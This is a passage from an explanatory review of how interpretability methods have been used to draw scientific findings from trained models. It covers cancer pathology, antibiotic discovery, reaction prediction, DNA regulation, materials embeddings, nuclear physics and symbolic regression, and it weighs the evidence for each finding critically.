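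Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Until larger studies confirm it, the result would be better described as a promising lead. Goodfire says experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that a clinical study at 15 British sites is using Pleiades. It also reports that the model has an 89% success rate for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when combined with protein markers. Those figures describe the whole system, so they aren't a test of the eleven measures.

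### Tumour cells beside fat

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of 3,652 patients at a hospital in Graz, Austria. The patients had stage II or III colorectal cancer, which has not yet spread to distant organs. Doctors find it hard to tell which stage II patients need chemotherapy after surgery. A separate network, trained on pathologists' outlines of tumours, first picked out the areas in and around the tumour on each slide, and the survival network used only patches from those areas. Its training data included how long the patients survived, but not which features of a patch mattered.

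Wulczyn and colleagues tested the network on 1,239 other patients from the same years and on 738 from later years. Its AUROC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in the first group (interval 0.66 to 0.73) and 0.69 in the second (interval 0.64 to 0.72). The network's measured accuracy is lower than that of Goodfire's small model, but its intervals are about a fifth as wide, so we know its accuracy much more precisely.

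Nine facts that doctors record, such as how far the tumour has grown and the patient's age, explained only 18% of the variation in the survival network's risk scores. To explain more of it, the researchers used a separate network, which had learned to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike. They gave it 100,000 small patches of tumour slides and used its activations to group the patches into 200 clusters that looked similar. For each patient, they calculated the share of patches in each cluster and used these shares to predict the survival network's score. All 200 clusters together explained 73% of the variation in one test group and 80% in the other, and just ten explained about 60%.

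This provides a measure of agreement, which Goodfire's distillation lacks. The researchers used only the survival network's scores, without looking inside it, much as BinProp finds chess motifs from an engine's evaluations.

The cluster with the highest average risk score, 2.76 compared with 0.97 for the next-highest, contained patches showing small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour-adipose feature. A patient's share of these patches predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did, with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first test group and 0.68 in the second. They chose the feature for its link to the network's scores, not to survival, so it is unlikely that it predicted survival just by chance as the best of 200 clusters.

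The feature still predicted survival among patients whose tumours had all reached the same depth category. This suggests that it reflected more than tumour depth, even though deeper tumours reach more fat.

The researchers then tried to teach the pattern to two pathologists and three other members of the team, who studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and judged 200 new ones, half of which belonged to the cluster. They agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87% to 95.5% of the new patches, where guessing would give 50%. This result is much clearer than the chess study's, which tested each concept on only four new puzzles. But the task was also easier, because the learners only had to recognise a pattern, not use it.

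### Pathologists find the same thing

In a later study by Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues, pathologists looked for the feature the network had found. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, report that the pathologists' assessments were reliable and helped predict outcomes. Judging a patient's risk in this way is more useful than recognising a patch, and pathologists can do it without running the network.

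Another group of pathologists found nearly the same sign without AI and published it in 2021, the same year as Wulczyn and colleagues, under the name SARIFA. In SARIFA, tumour cells touch fat at the tumour's growing edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them. Reitsam and colleagues checked 175 of the published patches that showed the network's feature. All of the 25 most typical patches met the definition of SARIFA, as did 67% of all 175. They also checked 125 patches without the feature, and none met the definition.

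This agreement is good evidence that the network's feature is not just a quirk of the slides from Graz. It also means people didn't need the network to make the discovery.

The human definition may be the better one. Some patches in the machine's cluster showed inflammation or groups of nerve cells that only looked like cancer. Reitsam and colleagues also examined 138 tumours without direct contact between cancer and fat. About a third had the broader feature, but those patients did not have significantly worse outcomes. With so few patients, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that contact is what matters.

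*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) found that the feature most strongly linked to cancer in the lymph nodes was inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells. Reitsam and colleagues checked 35 patches from that study and only 11 met the definition of SARIFA, so the result is better treated as a related finding than as a replication. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, concludes that direct contact between tumour and fat cells predicts worse outcomes in colorectal cancer. All the studies it includes used existing records, where differences in treatment can distort the results.

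Nobody has yet shown that contact with fat makes the cancer more dangerous. Tumour cells might take up fatty acids from nearby fat cells and use them to grow. In support of this, Reitsam and colleagues found worse outcomes in patients whose tumours had high activity in two genes that help cells take up and transport fatty acids. But an aggressive tumour might also grow with a ragged edge that reaches into the fat, in which case the contact would be a sign of aggressiveness rather than a cause. Pathologists could use the contact to estimate a patient's risk either way, but a drug that stopped tumour cells from taking up fat would help only if they use it to grow.

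## Attribution scores checked in the laboratory: antibiotics, reactions and gene regulation

When a model's prediction seems to depend on one atom in a molecule or one letter of DNA, researchers can often change that atom or letter and measure what happens. A chemist can make the molecule without the atom, and a geneticist can change two letters of a cell's DNA. Researchers can't do the same with a patient's tumour, for example by adding fat to see whether the cancer gets worse.

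### How attribution divides up a prediction

Suppose a network scores molecules for how likely they are to kill bacteria. It looks for a ring, a fluorine atom and a methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens), each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 0.7 × ring × fluorine + 0.2 × methyl

A molecule with all three parts scores 0.9. The gradient, or change in score per unit change in a part, is 0.7 for the ring, 0.7 for the fluorine and 0.2 for the methyl group. Substitution removes or replaces one part and measures the change in score, which gives the same three numbers. They add up to 1.6, more than the molecule's score, because the ring and the fluorine raise the score only when both are present, and each is credited with the pair's full 0.7.

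In a real network the two methods can disagree. A score close to its maximum barely responds to small changes, so the gradient may be almost zero for an atom whose removal would halve the score. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a blank input x′ and moving in a straight line to the real input x:

attribution of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for part i along the line

At the start of the line there is no fluorine, so the gradient for the ring is 0. At the end it is 0.7, and the average is 0.35. The fluorine also gets 0.35 and the methyl group gets 0.2, so the three scores add up to 0.9. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give the same scores here. They average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The ring contributes 0.7 if it is added after the fluorine but nothing if it is added before.

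Both methods explain a difference from a comparison input, so a researcher has to choose what counts as blank, and the scores can change with that choice. A search for a minimal fragment needs only a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the search can delete only the methyl group, which leaves a score of 0.7, so it returns the ring and the fluorine.

Such explanations are hard to check on real molecules. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) points out that chemical data sets have labels for whole molecules but not for the atoms responsible. *WOMBAT* (2026) avoids this problem by using a network whose weights are known, so the correct explanation is known too. The network detects a fluorine bonded to any other atom and a carbon double-bonded to oxygen.

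Plain gradients ranked the relevant atoms above the irrelevant ones 79% of the time on average, and integrated gradients did so 71%. A third method, PGExplainer, did no better than guessing. Out of 9,999 explanations, plain gradients got three completely right and the other two methods got none.

"Completely right" is a strict standard. Several methods gave no credit to the fluorine's neighbour, but replacing that neighbour with any other atom would not change the score. The score depends on the bond, and *WOMBAT* suggests that methods which remove bonds might do better. Integrated gradients made a more serious error in missing the oxygen in the double bond, because a chemist who relied on this method would overlook half of a group that the network detects.

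### A new class of antibiotics

In 2024, Felix Wong and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used a fragment search to find a new structural class of antibiotics, meaning a group of compounds with a shared chemical core. They first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for whether they stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether they harmed human cells, and trained graph neural networks on the results. These networks treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each layer updates the numbers that represent an atom using those of its neighbours, and the network then combines the numbers for all the atoms into one score.

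The networks scored 12,076,365 compounds. In each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, Wong and colleagues looked for a fragment that still scored high for activity on its own. The search starts with the whole molecule and strips bonds and rings from its edges. It can't try every possible sequence of deletions, so it focuses on the promising ones.

Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the ones that worked came disproportionately from the classes that the fragments defined. One class was active against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists common antibiotics, and against enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin. Bacteria did not easily become resistant to this class. In mice, it reduced the number of MRSA bacteria in skin and thigh infections.

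The class seems to work by disrupting the proton motive force, a gradient across the membrane that bacteria need to store energy. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong calls the evidence for this "pretty strong" and says the compounds do no substantial damage to human cell membranes. The mechanism is less new than the chemical class, since halicin, an antibiotic candidate the same laboratory found in 2020, appears to work in a similar way.

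The fragment could not have revealed this mechanism, because the training data recorded only whether bacteria grew and whether human cells survived, and contained nothing about membranes. The fragment shows only which part of a molecule is enough for a high score, not what that part does to a bacterium or whether it would kill bacteria by itself.

The laboratory tests confirm that the compounds work, but they would have done so even if Wong and colleagues had chosen the same compounds at random. The higher success rate among the fragment-based classes is more informative, because random selection would not have produced it. It suggests that the networks had learned a real link between structure and activity, though they could have learned it without representing anything about how the compounds kill bacteria.

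A shared fragment also doesn't guarantee shared activity. Chemists call two molecules an "activity cliff" when they have almost the same structure but very different potency. *GraphCliff* (Kim and Kang, 2025) found that ordinary graph networks give such molecules nearly the same activations. If a network hardly distinguishes two molecules, no attribution method can use it to find the atom that makes one of them much more potent. Kim and Kang built a network that keeps more information about each atom's immediate surroundings, and it made better predictions for both cliffs and ordinary compounds.

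More recent work has tried to measure whether a fragment makes chemical sense. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calculates a hit rate, the share of molecules whose top-scoring fragment belongs to a type that published research links to the property. It also measures whether one fragment has more than half of the total attribution. If three fragments have 60%, 25% and 15%, a chemist knows which one to keep or replace, but a split of 35%, 33% and 32% would be little help.

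The hit rate helps catch a network that relies on irrelevant features. But it has the same weakness as matching protein features to a database, since a fragment from an unknown class of antibiotics would count as a miss.

### Right products for the wrong reasons

In *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021) used attribution to look for mistakes in the Molecular Transformer, a network that reads the ingredients of a chemical reaction as text and writes out the product. It had learned from reactions in US patents and predicted about 90% of products correctly.

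Every atom in the input helps explain why the network predicted a particular product, because leaving any out would make the product wrong. Kovács and colleagues therefore chose reactions with two plausible products and attributed the difference between the two products' probabilities to parts of the input. They compared each part's attribution with an even share. For example, if the difference is 0.025 and the input has 25 characters, an even share is 0.001 per character, and a group of atoms with much more than that probably matters.

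One of these reactions, epoxidation, adds an oxygen atom across a double bond. In a molecule with two double bonds, the reaction favours the one with more carbon groups attached, because it is richer in electrons. The Molecular Transformer gave the correct product a probability of 0.43 and the alternative about 0.405. Integrated gradients assigned large positive scores to the two methyl groups that cause this preference in the real reaction.

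The network also predicted the correct product in two more epoxidations from the chemical literature, one of which used an oxidant that appeared only 14 times in the training data. Kovács and colleagues conclude that it was right for the right reason. They may be correct, but guessing at random between two products would get both examples right a quarter of the time.

The results were different for the Friedel–Crafts reaction, which attaches a group of atoms to a benzene ring. If one of the ring's six corners already carries a fluorine atom, the new group mostly goes to the opposite corner, called the para position. Other groups, such as nitro groups, direct it to a meta position, two corners away. In a reaction described in one patent, the para product formed with a yield of 90%, and the Molecular Transformer predicted it correctly. But the fluorine got a low attribution, while one of the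 reagents got a much higher one.

Kovács and colleagues then replaced the fluorine with groups that direct to the meta position, but the network still predicted para products. In one case the attribution for the new group correctly favoured the meta product, but this wasn't enough to change the prediction. The original prediction agreed with a real experiment. Only the substitutions, together with textbook knowledge of what those groups do, showed that the network had not learned the chemistry behind it.

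The cause was the training data, in which para products were so common that always predicting "para" would be right for 98% of these reactions. To confirm this, Kovács and colleagues trained new copies of the network on artificial reactions and tested each one on 177 para and 177 meta reactions. With 3,100 of each kind in training, the network predicted equal numbers of each. With 2,790 para and 310 meta reactions, it was biased toward para, though less so after longer training. With 3,000 para and 30 meta reactions, it never learned to predict meta products.

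This shows that the imbalance can produce the bias. It is weaker evidence that the network learned the chemistry from balanced data, because guessing could also produce equal numbers of para and meta predictions.

The network also gave a plainly wrong answer for a Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules into a six-membered ring, but the reason was simpler. Kovács and colleagues searched for the training reactions with the most similar activations and found that one was an error in the data and two were reactions of a different type. The whole data set contained only seven Diels–Alder reactions.

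They also found that the 90% accuracy was itself misleading. Chemists often patent long series of similar molecules, so a random split puts close relatives in both the training and test sets. To measure this, Kovács and colleagues used Tanimoto similarity, which divides the number of structural features that two molecules share by the number that appear in either one. After a random split, 78% of test reactions had a product with a similarity above 0.5 to some product in the training set. They then retrained the Molecular Transformer and a graph network, WLDN5, without such close relatives:

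| Highest similarity allowed between test and training products | Molecular Transformer (% correct) | WLDN5 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90.4 | 85.6 |
| 0.6 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 0.4 | 74.6 | 69.3 |

The new test probably also included more rare reactions, which may explain some of the drop. Removing close relatives raised the number of distinct reaction types in the test set from about 3,000 to 4,900. Even so, a network that gets nine in ten patent reactions right may do much worse on a molecule unlike any in the patents, which is where a chemist would most want a prediction.

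### Spacing rules in DNA

Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and help switch genes on and off. Each recognises a short pattern of letters called a motif, but motifs are common and most have no protein attached. Biologists have long suspected that the arrangement of neighbouring motifs matters.

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) measured where four of these proteins attach to the DNA of mouse stem cells, at single-letter resolution. They trained a network, BPNet, to predict the measurements from 147,974 stretches of DNA, each 1,000 letters long. On chromosomes left out of training, its predictions of where the proteins attach matched the data about as closely as a repeat of the experiment would.

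Avsec and colleagues used DeepLIFT to find out which DNA letters mattered. It takes the difference between the model's prediction for a sequence and its prediction for a blank sequence, and divides that difference among the letters. The researchers then grouped similar high-scoring stretches into motifs. This worked better than looking for frequent patterns, because some patterns are frequent for irrelevant reasons. For example, 83% of the most common exact distances between motifs came from the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. Within these remains, DeepLIFT gave high scores to the short sections that predicted binding and low scores to most of the rest.

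Avsec and colleagues next ran experiments on the network. They placed one motif in random DNA and recorded the height h of the predicted signal for its protein. They then added a second motif at various distances d and calculated:

effect(d) = h with both motifs / h with the first motif alone

For example, if the height rises from 10 to 15, the effect is 1.5. A motif for the protein Sox2 increased the predicted binding of another protein, Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not increase that of Sox2. Nanog's binding also rose and fell with distance, peaking about every 10.5 letters. That is one full turn of the DNA double helix, so motifs 21 letters apart face the same way and motifs 26 letters apart face opposite ways.

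Avsec and colleagues tested some of BPNet's predictions by editing the DNA of living cells, and the results matched. In a region with both motifs, they changed two letters in either the Sox2 motif or the Nanog motif. Changing the Sox2 motif stopped Sox2 from binding there, almost eliminated Nanog binding around that motif, and weakened Nanog binding at its own motif nearby. Changing the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding at and around that motif but had no noticeable effect on Sox2.

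The experiment shows that the DNA sequence affects binding in this region, because the researchers changed the DNA and the binding changed. It is much less direct evidence for the spacing rule, because the edits damaged motifs without moving them. To test the rule, someone could insert five letters between two motifs, which would turn them to opposite sides of the helix, and then insert another five to bring them back. If the rule is right, Nanog's binding should fall after the first insertion and mostly recover after the second.

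Avsec and colleagues have other evidence for the rule. Nanog motifs in the mouse genome tend to be multiples of about 10.5 letters apart. However, the team located these motifs partly by their DeepLIFT scores, which might favour motifs at the distances where BPNet predicts stronger binding. The laboratory measurements are more convincing evidence, since they show stronger Nanog binding at those distances.

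BPNet could predict the effects of the edits correctly just by learning that Nanog's signal is higher when certain letters occur nearby, without representing proteins touching each other. The biological reason for the 10.5-letter pattern is also open. Nanog might bind better next to partner proteins on the same side of the DNA, or it might attach to the outward-facing side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome. BPNet would make the same prediction in either case.

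### An enzyme's preferences

A network can also learn the biases of the laboratory method that produced its data. To map nucleosomes, biologists use an enzyme called MNase, which cuts the exposed DNA between them. The ends of the surviving fragments show roughly where each nucleosome was. But MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others, especially those rich in the letters A and T, so the ends also reflect the enzyme's cutting bias.

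Testing the network on other chromosomes won't reveal this problem. MNase cut those too, so a network that learns the bias will make better predictions on them.

*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) presents PISA, an attribution method that can separate the two. PISA comes from the Stowers Institute in Kansas City and builds on BPNet. It gives each letter a separate score for its effect on each position in the predicted signal, whereas DeepLIFT gave each letter one score for its effect on the whole signal.

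This also shows effects that would otherwise cancel out. If a motif lowers the signal by 4 at its centre and raises it by 2 on either side, its total score is zero. McAnany and colleagues found an example in fruit flies, where repeats of the letters C and A create a small dip in DNA accessibility with a rise on each side. When they replaced 712 of these repeats with random letters in the model's input, the predicted dip vanished but the total signal barely changed.

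In yeast, they trained a network to predict the left and right ends of the MNase fragments separately. A letter that shifts a nucleosome should affect both ends, while a letter that only makes it easier for the enzyme to cut should affect the nearest end. For a letter near the left end:

left-end score = effect on the nucleosome + effect on the enzyme

right-end score = effect on the nucleosome

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the effect on the enzyme. If a letter scores 0.5 for the left end and 0.2 for the right, the effect on the enzyme is 0.3. McAnany and colleagues did this across the genome, trained one network on the bias alone, and then trained another to predict what remained. The calculation assumes that both ends of a nucleosome move together, which isn't always true. It still removed more of the bias than two existing methods.

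Before the correction, the biological motifs were hard to tell from those that reflected the enzyme. Afterwards, the main motifs were ones biologists already knew to affect nucleosomes, including those of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1.

McAnany and colleagues also inserted motifs at every position in the yeast genome, again only in the corrected network's input, and found 4,498 points that seemed to act as barriers, blocking a motif's effect on nucleosomes further along. More than half were within 100 letters of boundaries that other researchers had found by measuring how the DNA folds, which supports the barriers' locations. Many of the barriers contained several runs of the letter A, which no known yeast protein binds. Nobody understands how such runs would form a boundary, or has yet edited them to see whether the boundaries disappear.

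McAnany and colleagues edited yeast DNA near a gene called *PHO5*, where a nucleosome covers a binding site. They had an algorithm search for up to three single-letter changes that the network predicted would expose the site. Two of the changes it chose created a new Abf1 motif about 20 letters away. In living yeast, the nucleosome moved to the right and exposed the site, as predicted. A second design also worked, but the prediction for a third was wrong.

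Two of the three designs worked, which is encouraging for such a specific task. These successes reveal little new biology, though, since biologists already knew that Abf1 motifs affect nucleosomes. The failed design might be more instructive, because it shows that the network fails to capture something about this stretch of DNA.

McAnany and colleagues stress that PISA reveals the sequence rules a network has learned, not the proteins and mechanisms behind them. In fruit flies, their network predicts that a motif for the protein Zelda leads to a chemical mark on nearby nucleosomes. Zelda might recruit the enzyme that makes the mark, or it might only open up the DNA for the enzyme. Deleting the motif from a living fly should reduce the mark in either case, so to tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to open the same DNA without Zelda and see whether the mark still appears.

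## Embedding geometry and fitted formulas in chemistry and physics

Attribution scores show which atoms or DNA letters affect a prediction, but not the general rule that connects them. Researchers in chemistry and physics have looked for such rules in two ways. Some study the geometry of a network's embeddings, the numbers it starts with for each word or token, much as Goodfire mapped how Evo 2 represents species. Others fit an equation to numbers that the network computes.

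### A periodic table from research abstracts

*Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network, Word2vec, on about 1.5 million abstracts about inorganic materials. For each word, the network predicts which other words appear within eight places of it, and the 200 weights it learns for that word are the word's embedding. Words that appear near similar words therefore get similar embeddings. The five materials with embeddings closest to that of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, were all battery materials of the same type, although the network treated chemical formulas as arbitrary strings of characters.

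Differences between embeddings also had some meaning. For example:

ferromagnetic − NiFe + IrMn ≈ antiferromagnetic

The alloy NiFe is ferromagnetic and IrMn is antiferromagnetic, so this is correct. The embeddings got about half of such analogies right.

Tshitoyan and colleagues then flattened the embeddings of 100 element names into a two-dimensional map. Similar elements clustered together, and the clusters ran from the alkali metals to the noble gases, much as in the periodic table. The embeddings also helped a second network predict how much energy crystals release or absorb when they form. Its average error was 0.056 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.1 in an earlier study that used hand-picked properties of the elements.

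Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that the network learned concepts like the periodic table without any instruction in materials science. Nobody labelled the elements, but the chemists who wrote the abstracts knew the periodic table, and they describe sodium and potassium in similar terms because the two behave alike. The map shows that a network can recover this knowledge from people's writing, which is much easier than recovering it from experiments.

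### Predicting thermoelectric materials

The embeddings may be more useful for connecting facts that no single paper puts together. Tshitoyan and colleagues looked for new thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. They ranked materials by how closely each one's embedding pointed in the same direction as the embedding of the word "thermoelectric":

similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of embeddings a and b is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some materials ranked highly even though no abstract mentioned them alongside "thermoelectric" or a related term. For example, the network associated CsAgGa₂Se₄ with terms such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which it also associated with thermoelectrics.

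The team tested whether such rankings could have guided research by training separate embeddings on the abstracts published before each year from 2001 to 2018. From each embedding, they took the top 50 materials that nobody in those abstracts had studied as thermoelectrics. Within five years, researchers were on average eight times as likely to study one of these as a random unstudied material. But most good thermoelectrics need a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material can't have, and researchers were only three times as likely to study one of the top 50 as a random material with a band gap.

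CuGaTe₂ was one of the top five materials from the 2009 embeddings. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and by 2019 it was among the best known. Two others took eight or nine years to appear in the literature as promising thermoelectrics. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, and both contain expensive or toxic elements.

The backtest measures which materials people went on to study, whereas Jain said the algorithm could identify things "that people should study but haven't studied so far". A material that resembles known thermoelectrics is an obvious next candidate, so the embeddings could score well on the backtest by matching researchers' choices, even if the materials turned out to be poor thermoelectrics. The same problem affects the team's finding, from a manual literature search, that 48 of the first 150 predictions from the full set of abstracts had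 already been studied in papers outside their collection.

Calculations of the power factor, one component of a thermoelectric's performance, are better evidence of quality. The top ten predictions had an average power factor of 40.8 in the team's units, compared with 17.0 for known thermoelectrics and 11.5 for all the unstudied candidates. The calculations use quantum mechanics and don't depend on the abstracts, but they are rough, and their ranking of materials had a correlation of only 0.31 with laboratory measurements. The embeddings' ranking had a higher correlation, 0.59 across 83 materials, but some of the abstracts may have described how well those materials performed.

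### A helix of protons and neutrons

In nuclear physics, a network can learn from measurements instead of from what physicists have written. A nucleus has Z protons and N neutrons, or A particles in total. Its binding energy is the energy it would take to pull them all apart. Since 1935, physicists have estimated it with the semi-empirical mass formula:

E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

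The first term grows with the number of particles. The next three lower the binding energy because particles at the surface have fewer neighbours, protons repel each other, and an unequal mix of protons and neutrons forces some into higher energy states. The last term, δ, is positive if Z and N are both even and negative if both are odd, because protons pair with protons and neutrons with neutrons. The formula doesn't account for the extra stability of nuclei with a "magic number" of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 28 or 50.

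In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict binding energies and other properties of 3,363 nuclei. Each value of Z (the number of protons) and N (the number of neutrons) was a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that 50 is closer to 51 than to 7. The researchers plotted the learned embeddings along the three directions in which they varied most. The numbers lay in order along a helix, with the even numbers separate from the odd ones.

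Moving along the helix's axis raises the predicted energy, as the formula's first term does, and the even–odd split matches the pairing term. Kitouni and colleagues also compared the formula with the main patterns in the network's last hidden layer. One resembled the first term, another resembled the pairing term, and a third had steps like those in the standard correction for magic numbers.

They then fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its shape to see how the predictions would change. Stretching it had much the same effect as increasing the first term. Widening it made the energy fall more steeply on either side of the best balance of protons and neutrons, as a larger fourth term would. These effects show that the network uses the helix, which the resemblance alone could not show.

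But the helix comes from a training setting rather than from the physics of nuclei. Kitouni and colleagues had trained their networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When they left it out, the network's predictions were about as accurate, but the embeddings formed a continuous curve that was not a helix. The researchers suggest that circling around zero keeps the embeddings small while leaving enough space between them.

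The ordering and the even–odd split seem more reliable. Networks in which these patterns were stronger tended to do better on nuclei left out of training. *Optimizing artificial neural networks for dipole strength predictions in light nuclei* (2026) found similar ordering, averaged across 100 networks trained to predict a different nuclear property. However, neighbouring nuclei are alike in many ways, so similar embeddings for neighbouring numbers would help predict almost any property. The ordering alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the terms of the formula.

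The inputs researchers choose can also affect what they find. In *NuCLR* (2023), an earlier study, the magic numbers appeared clearly early in training when the network received the textbook formula's predictions as an input. The formula already captured the overall trend, so the network may have had little to learn at first except the formula's errors. The final embeddings were similar with or without this input.

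### Trading error against length

Symbolic regression turns such patterns into equations. A typical program starts with random formulas, alters and combines them, and keeps those that fit best for their length, which is roughly the number of variables, constants and operations they contain. Longer formulas can usually fit the numbers more closely, but they may do so by reproducing noise or the network's own mistakes. The program therefore lists the best formula it found at each length, and the researcher needs a rule for choosing among them.

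Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, choose the formula with the largest proportional drop in error for each unit of added length:

score = (ln(error of the next shorter formula) − ln(error of this one)) / added length

In one test, a network learned to predict the motion of simulated particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The table shows some of the formulas the program fitted to a number that the network computes for each pair of particles. Here m is the mass of the attracting particle, and Δx and Δy are the components of the separation.

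| Length | Best formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6mΔx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6mΔx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5mΔx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59mΔy − 15.5mΔx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55mΔy − 15.5mΔx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The rule selects the formula of length 16, which has the right form. Δx and Δy grow in proportion to r, so dividing them by r² gives a force that falls as 1/r. The next formula adds a constant that barely reduces the error.

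The rule can also choose a formula that is too simple. For a force proportional to 1/r², applying it to the published errors narrowly favours a formula of length 12 that depends on Δy but leaves out Δx. A formula of length 20 includes both and has about a ninth of the error, so a physicist would want to look at the whole list of formulas.

Even a formula that fits well may explain little. Kitouni and colleagues applied symbolic regression to two patterns in the last hidden layer of their nuclear network and combined the results:

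E = k₁(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + k₂ × 0.97^N + b

Its typical error was about 4,600 kiloelectronvolts (keV), compared with 8,000 for the textbook formula. Searching the nuclear data directly for a formula with the same number of constants gave considerably worse results, so the network helped. With the fitted value of k₁, the first part gives about 7,900 keV per particle for light nuclei, close to the usual average of roughly 8,000. But the sine has no obvious physical meaning, and Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is harder to interpret than the textbook one. They also measured its error on the same nuclei they used to fit its constants, so we don't know how well it would predict others.

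### Messages that match forces

Cranmer and colleagues made their networks easier to read by designing them to resemble Newtonian mechanics. In their graph networks, each node represents a particle. One function takes a pair of particles and computes a list of numbers called a "message". The network adds up all the messages to a particle, just as the forces on a particle add up in Newtonian mechanics. A second function then turns the total into the particle's acceleration.

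They trained these networks on simulations of particles under known forces and tested whether the main components of the messages were combinations of the true force's components. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The table covers four types of force, each in two and three dimensions.

| Constraint on the messages | Match with the true force (R²) | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 numbers) | 0.00–0.04 | 0 of 8 |
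| Only 2 or 3 numbers, one per dimension | 0.95–1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Penalty on large values | 0.98–1.00, but 0.00 for electric charges | 6 of 8 |
| Penalty on information | 0.19–0.88 | 4 of 8 |

Cranmer and colleagues sketch a proof of why the constraint matters. Ignore mass, and let g be the function that turns the total message into an acceleration. If one particle sends message m₁ and exerts force f₁, an accurate network must have g(m₁) = f₁. If a second particle sends m₂ and exerts f₂, then:

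g(m₁ + m₂) = f₁ + f₂ = g(m₁) + g(m₂)

A continuous function that is additive in this way must be linear. If the messages have as many components as the force, g can be reversed, and the messages are the true forces after some combination of rotating and stretching. With 100 components, g usually can't be reversed, and the messages can contain other numbers that cancel out or have no effect on g's output.

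The match with forces therefore comes largely from the network's design. The researchers decided that influences come from pairs of particles and add up, and in the most successful version they also set the number of components each influence has. The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance, mass and charge, and symbolic regression then recovered this relationship.

A network's accuracy did not indicate whether the force could be read from its messages. For electric charges in three dimensions, the network with the penalty on large values had a slightly lower prediction error than the one with three-number messages (0.94 against 0.99), but its main message components had almost no relation to the force (R² of 0.002 against 0.980). The force might still have been spread across components that the researchers didn't examine, but in that case this method could not have recovered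 it.

Symbolic regression failed on the same simulations without a network, partly because there were too many combinations to search. If a law consists of two unknown functions with a billion candidates each, a direct search would have to cover 10¹⁸ pairs. A trained network lets the researcher fit each function separately, which leaves two billion candidates.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer they didn't know. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The network could send 100 numbers in each message but used only one, and symbolic regression turned its two functions into a formula:

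density excess = C₁ + S / (C₂ + C₃M)

S = sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass and r is the distance to that neighbour. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand and 0.421 for always guessing the same value. The 2025 review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* calls this result remarkable.

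The new formula roughly adds up the mass inside a sphere, as the hand-designed formula does with a fixed radius. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, which makes a neighbour's weight drop abruptly at a certain distance. A neighbour 20% closer than that distance counts for 99% of the full weight, and one 20% farther away counts for about 2%. The new formula has seven adjustable constants, compared with three in the hand-designed one, so its radius can be fitted too. Some of its advantage may come from this extra flexibility, and some from the different way it uses the halo's own mass.

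The strongest evidence for the formula is how well it extends to new cases. Cranmer and colleagues removed the halos in the densest surroundings, about 20% of the total, then repeated the whole procedure and got a formula of the same form. The formula was less accurate than the network on the remaining halos, with an error of 0.081 against 0.063, but much more accurate on the removed ones, with an error of 0.089 against 0.142.

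All these halos came from one simulation, which was programmed with the law of gravity. The formula is a new summary of that law's consequences, and only observations could show how well it describes the real universe.

### Newton's law from the solar system

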